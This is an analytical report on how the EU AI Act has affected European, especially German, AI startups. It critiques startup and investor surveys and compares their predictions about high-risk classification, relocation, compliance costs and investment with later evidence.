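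The Institute did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption because the Commission had not yet issued guidance on it. Applying it would lower the high-risk share, though perhaps not by much, since the exemption does not cover regulated products or systems that profile people.

The Commission's draft guidelines on broadly marketed systems might raise the share. Only 14 of the 111 generative AI startups in the count (13%) were high-risk, about half the overall rate. Many generative AI products are general tools for writing or searching, and under the draft guidelines these could be high-risk if the provider doesn't clearly exclude uses such as screening job applicants. The Institute finished its classification before the guidelines came out.

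### Why the startup count does not refute the Commission

The Commission's range of 5% to 15% is a share of applications, but the Institute counted companies. The Institute's data therefore don't support its conclusion that the range "does not apply to German AI startups".

The startups had 3.9 use cases each on average. If every startup had exactly this number, and each use case had the same independent chance *p* of being high-risk, the share of startups with at least one high-risk use case would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^3.9. This share equals 25.4% when *p* is about 7%, which is within the Commission's range.

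But 7% is close to the lowest share consistent with the count. The share of use cases would be about 6.5% if every high-risk startup had exactly one high-risk use case, and about 25% if all of their use cases were high-risk. The true share is probably some way above 7%, because startups specialise. A company that makes software for reading X-rays, for example, is likely to have several medical products. The share would exceed the Commission's upper limit of 15% if high-risk startups averaged more than about 2.3 high-risk use cases out of 3.9, which is quite possible.

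The Institute could largely answer the question with data it already has, because its models classified all 2,451 use cases separately. It published the results only by startup.

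## What startups and investors predicted, and what has happened

In the startup survey of December 2022, about half of the startups expected the AI Act to slow their AI development, and most investors expected it to make European AI startups less competitive. Since then, AI use in Germany has grown quickly, and the available evidence does not show many startups leaving because of the Act. But the high-risk duties have not taken effect, so most predictions are still untested.

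### Who answered, and what they said

appliedAI reached the startups through Hub France IA and other national AI associations, and collected their answers between mid-October and mid-November 2022 in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. It cites older counts of about 500 AI startups in France, Germany and Sweden and 1,600 across Europe, so 113 is a respectable number. But companies chose whether to answer, and those worried about the Act had more reason to. The 15 venture capital firms began answering a separate questionnaire in early November. Only 60% of them had looked at the Act before, and only superficially.

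| Question | Number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Startups: risk class of the main product | 113 | 33% high-risk, 15% unsure |
| Startups: effect on the company | 142 (several allowed) | 51% slower development, about 16% positive, about 12% relocating or stopping AI work |
| Startups: cost of compliance | 63 | 50% between €160,000 and €330,000, about 20% more |
| Investors: competitiveness of EU AI startups | 14 | 73% expect a decline |
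| Investors: where they might move money | 19 (several allowed) | 42% to non-AI startups in Europe, about 36% to AI startups outside it, 16% to AI startups in Europe |

The percentages in the last row come from ActuIA, an AI news site. Investors also expected to favour low-risk startups over high-risk ones.

### Problems with the figures

The survey's headline estimate was that 33% to 50% of the startups' systems would be high-risk. The upper figure includes the startups that were unsure, which brings the share to 48%, rounded up to 50%. Even 33% looks high compared with the 25.4% that the 2026 startup count later found in Germany. The survey's share should have been the lower of the two, because the survey asked about each company's main product, not its riskiest one. The startups may have overestimated their own risk, or the sample may have contained unusually many medical and recruitment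 companies.

According to the survey's summary, 16% of startups considered leaving the EU or giving up AI, but the figure in the main text is about 12%. This is probably because the first is a share of the 113 companies and the second a share of the 142 answers, since 18 answers would be 16% of the companies but just under 13% of the answers. If the 51% who expected slower development is also a share of answers, it corresponds to 72 companies, or 64% of the sample, and the share expecting a positive effect would likewise rise from 16% to about 20%.

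"Considering" is also appliedAI's word. The questionnaire option said that the company would relocate its AI activities outside the EU. appliedAI was right to soften this, because ticking a box didn't commit a startup to anything and the question gave no date. The result shows that some founders were thinking about leaving or stopping, not that 12% or 16% of startups would do it.

Another option in the same question contradicted itself. It was labelled "neutral impact" but explained as the costs of compliance outweighing the benefits, which is a negative view. It is impossible to tell whether respondents who chose it agreed with the label or the explanation.

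The answers to the cost question show little about actual costs. Just before asking for an estimate, the questionnaire gave the figures from the Commission's consultants, which ran from €159,000 to €330,050. Half of the 63 answers then fell between €160,000 and €330,000. Most of these companies had probably just repeated the figures they were shown, but appliedAI presented their answers as confirmation of the official estimate. One startup with four people answered that it could not estimate the cost.

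The investor questionnaire had similar weaknesses. Before the question about competitiveness, investors read that about 38% of startups would be high-risk and another 17% might be. Those may have been interim results, but both are higher than the final figures. The question about moving money listed three destinations and "other", but no option to leave investments as they were. The percentages correspond to 8, 7 and 3 answers out of 19, so two or three investors could have changed the overall result. The 73% is also inconsistent with its stated base of 14 investors, because no whole number out of 14 gives 73%, though 11 out of 15 does.

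### Relocation

The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) has the most detailed recent evidence on why startups leave the EU. The consultancy EY contacted 440 companies, nearly all founded in the EU, and used interviews with 71. Of those 71, 55 had moved to the United States and 13 to the United Kingdom. The founders' main reasons were access to a large single market and to funding, and in 11 cases investors had explicitly asked for the move.

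Founders also often complained about regulation. They described the AI Act as a barrier that slows experiments when a young company needs speed. They made similar complaints about data protection law, tax filing, notaries and rules on dismissing staff.

But the interviews cannot show whether the Act has made more startups leave. EY spoke to companies that had moved or started abroad, but not to a comparison group of companies that stayed. It also selected companies that moved between 2010 and 2024, so most moved before the Act entered into force in August 2024.

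Startups were already leaving Europe before the EU drafted an AI law. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, cited by the European Investment Bank, estimates that about 10% of EU scaleups (young, fast-growing companies) relocate abroad. Of European startups worth more than $1 billion, nearly 30% moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021. Compared with those figures, 12% to 16% of startups considering leaving or stopping is not alarming, although most of the companies appliedAI surveyed were at an earlier stage than scaleups.

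Each of the 71 companies had moved only part of its business. Many had done a "flip", in which a new foreign company becomes the owner of the European one. The engineers usually stay in Europe while sales staff work in the new market. One investor in the startup survey reported doing this with its first significant high-risk AI startup, "just for the risk of this kind of regulations". So the Act caused at least one relocation before it became law. But a company that flips must still meet the high-risk duties if it sells in the EU, as any foreign provider must.

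The 2026 startup count gives a rough upper limit on the share of German AI startups that have moved abroad. The appliedAI Institute for Europe began with 687 startups from its 2024 directory and reports dropping 69 that had closed, changed owners, moved their headquarters abroad or let their websites lapse. Those 69 are 10% of the total, so the share that moved abroad must be lower.

Founders' stated preferences don't suggest that they want to escape EU law either. The industry association Bitkom asked 133 tech startups where they would found a company today for its *Startup-Stimmung 2026* (2026). Half chose Germany again, 20% another EU country and 7% the United States. The AI Act applies in every EU country, so it can hardly be why a founder would prefer another EU country to Germany. Bitkom's startup surveys are not representative, and this one did not include founders who had already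 left.

### Slower development

AI use has grown fast among German companies. Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) puts the share of companies using AI at 36% in September 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. By September 2026 it was 57%, according to Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). Among tech startups, the share rose from 49% in 2023 to 82% in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 Bitkom found none without AI among the 102 it asked.

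These figures show that fear of the Act has not stopped companies from using AI altogether. They are much weaker evidence about AI development, which the startups had predicted would slow down. A company that gives its staff a chatbot counts as an AI user, but it isn't building a high-risk product. Development could also have grown quickly, yet more slowly than it would have without the Act.

Startups' worries about the Act have changed little. In Bitkom's *Startups setzen voll auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), 45% of 152 tech startups were sure that the Act would restrict their use or development of AI, and 43% saw a disadvantage against competitors in countries such as the United States or China. That is close to appliedAI's 51%, although the question and the sample were different. However, osna.fm reports that in a survey of 152 German tech startups, more named bureaucracy (63%), finding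 customers (61%) and raising money (52%) as problems than regulatory uncertainty (34%), which included data protection as well as the AI Act.

Companies in general also remain uncertain about the law. Euro Security's *German Bitkom*, an English version of Bitkom's 2025 results, reports that 53% of companies named legal uncertainty as an obstacle to AI, compared with 49% in the older Bitkom survey that appliedAI cited in 2023. AI use rose sharply over the same period, so evidently many companies adopt AI despite complaining about the law.

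The evidence on high-risk products is less reassuring. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. Some companies were deliberately limiting or avoiding high-risk AI, even where this lost them business. Others said that extra legal checks made development take longer, and that customers were afraid to buy AI systems that might later break the rules.

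This matches what the startups had predicted, but 15 interviews are too few to establish how common it is. The German AI Association, which had helped to distribute the startup survey, also supported this study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The details are often milder than the general complaint. A manager at Empion, an HR company, said that customers were very hesitant but that deals were not failing because of it. Management at Tiplu, which makes medical software, worried that the Act "could cause further delays", on top of the enormous effort that medical device law already required.

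In a similar case from the startup survey, the company developing software to predict rising brain pressure was seriously considering giving up high-risk medical AI for music and other creative work. It put the cost of certification under medical device law at €300,000 to €400,000, with a wait of around 12 months, and could not estimate what the AI Act would add. It had already abandoned a system to predict hospitals' need for donated blood, because the hospitals' data protection officers had no way to release the data. If the company did leave medicine, it would be hard to say how much the AI Act had contributed.

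### Compliance costs as companies see them

Companies still expect compliance to be expensive, but they rarely give amounts. According to Bitkom (2026), 93% of the German companies affected by the Act expect compliance to take fairly high or very high effort, and 56% of all companies surveyed think the Act does German business more harm than good. A legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it already needed expert opinions and was handling questions from customers long before any high-risk duty applied.

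The requirements that companies find hardest seem to have changed. In 2022 the startups rated data governance and risk management as the most difficult and considered technical documentation manageable. By 2025, documentation was among the complaints that Hacker and colleagues heard most consistently. The manufacturer Jungheinrich spoke of 20 or 50 documents that it would have to write and keep up to date.

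Part of this burden duplicates existing requirements. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlaps with existing German banking rules. For banks, then, the Commission was largely right that the necessary procedures already exist, but banks may have to document them twice.

The cost of compliance matters most for small startups. The median German AI startup had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, depending on its risk class. The appliedAI Institute for Europe uses an approximate range of €200,000 to €300,000 for compliance costs, which would be between 8% and 21% of that funding. The estimate is for a company with 50 employees, but many startups with so little funding are much smaller.

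### Investment

The investors' predictions are easier to test early than the startups', because what investors pay for a company depends on how they expect it to do in the future. If they expected high-risk startups to be worth less once the duties applied, they had reason to start paying less for them in 2023.

In the 2026 startup count, high-risk startups had raised €7.16 million on average, compared with €5.66 million for low-risk startups and €8.73 million for those with only transparency duties. The investors had expected high-risk startups to attract less money than low-risk ones, so their prediction appears to have been wrong.

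But this comparison is a poor test, because the funding data date from July 2024, a month before the Act entered into force, and cover all the money each startup had ever raised. Some of the companies were ten years old, so part of that money came in before the Commission had proposed the law. A few very well-funded companies also raise the averages, and high-risk startups are concentrated in fields such as health, where developing a product may take more capital. The Institute warns against reading the figures as evidence of what investors are willing to fund. A better test would use only funding rounds since August 2024 and compare high-risk startups with low-risk ones in the same industry.

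The prediction that money would move from AI to other European startups looks doubtful. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 74% of tech startups said they had noticed that companies with AI in their products find funding more easily. The survey recorded founders' impressions, not deals, but the result is the opposite of what the investors' most popular answer implied.

Not all investors shared the pessimism. Herman Kienhuis of Curiosity, a venture capital fund that specialises in AI, told Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) that his fund was not avoiding high-risk applications and that compliance could be a selling point. Almost three years later, companies told Hacker and colleagues that investors were becoming more sceptical of AI ventures because of compliance costs and legal uncertainty. The researchers give no figures on deals or valuations to support this.

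The EU's share of AI investment was already small when the Act was still a proposal, so it would be wrong to blame the Act for it. According to the startup survey's foreword, the EU accounted for 6% of global investment in AI startups, against 53% for the United States.

### Two readings of the same record

Critics of the Act can point to four years of legal uncertainty, during which companies have spent money on lawyers and delayed products without knowing which rules would apply to them. Some of that harm is real even if the high-risk duties turn out to be mild, because moving the deadline to 2027 or 2028 doesn't bring back a startup that avoided medical AI in 2025.

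Defenders of the Act answer that AI has spread quickly despite it and that startups leave mainly to find customers and capital. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, told Hacker and colleagues that nobody yet knows how the provisions will work in practice. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, added that companies' own lobbying had contributed to the delays they complained about.

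The defenders have better evidence against large claims, such as an exodus of startups or a collapse in AI use, but the critics have better evidence for the narrower claim that uncertainty has put some companies off high-risk products. Nobody knows how many companies, because these surveys don't count products that were never built.

The startups mainly predicted that the high-risk requirements themselves would slow them down. No provider has to meet those requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so there are no actual compliance costs to compare with the estimates and no mandatory assessments that could delay a launch. The effects may also take time to appear after the new dates. Some companies told Hacker and colleagues that they were waiting for working supervisory authorities before complying in full, and Bering expected those authorities to be lenient and understaffed at first.
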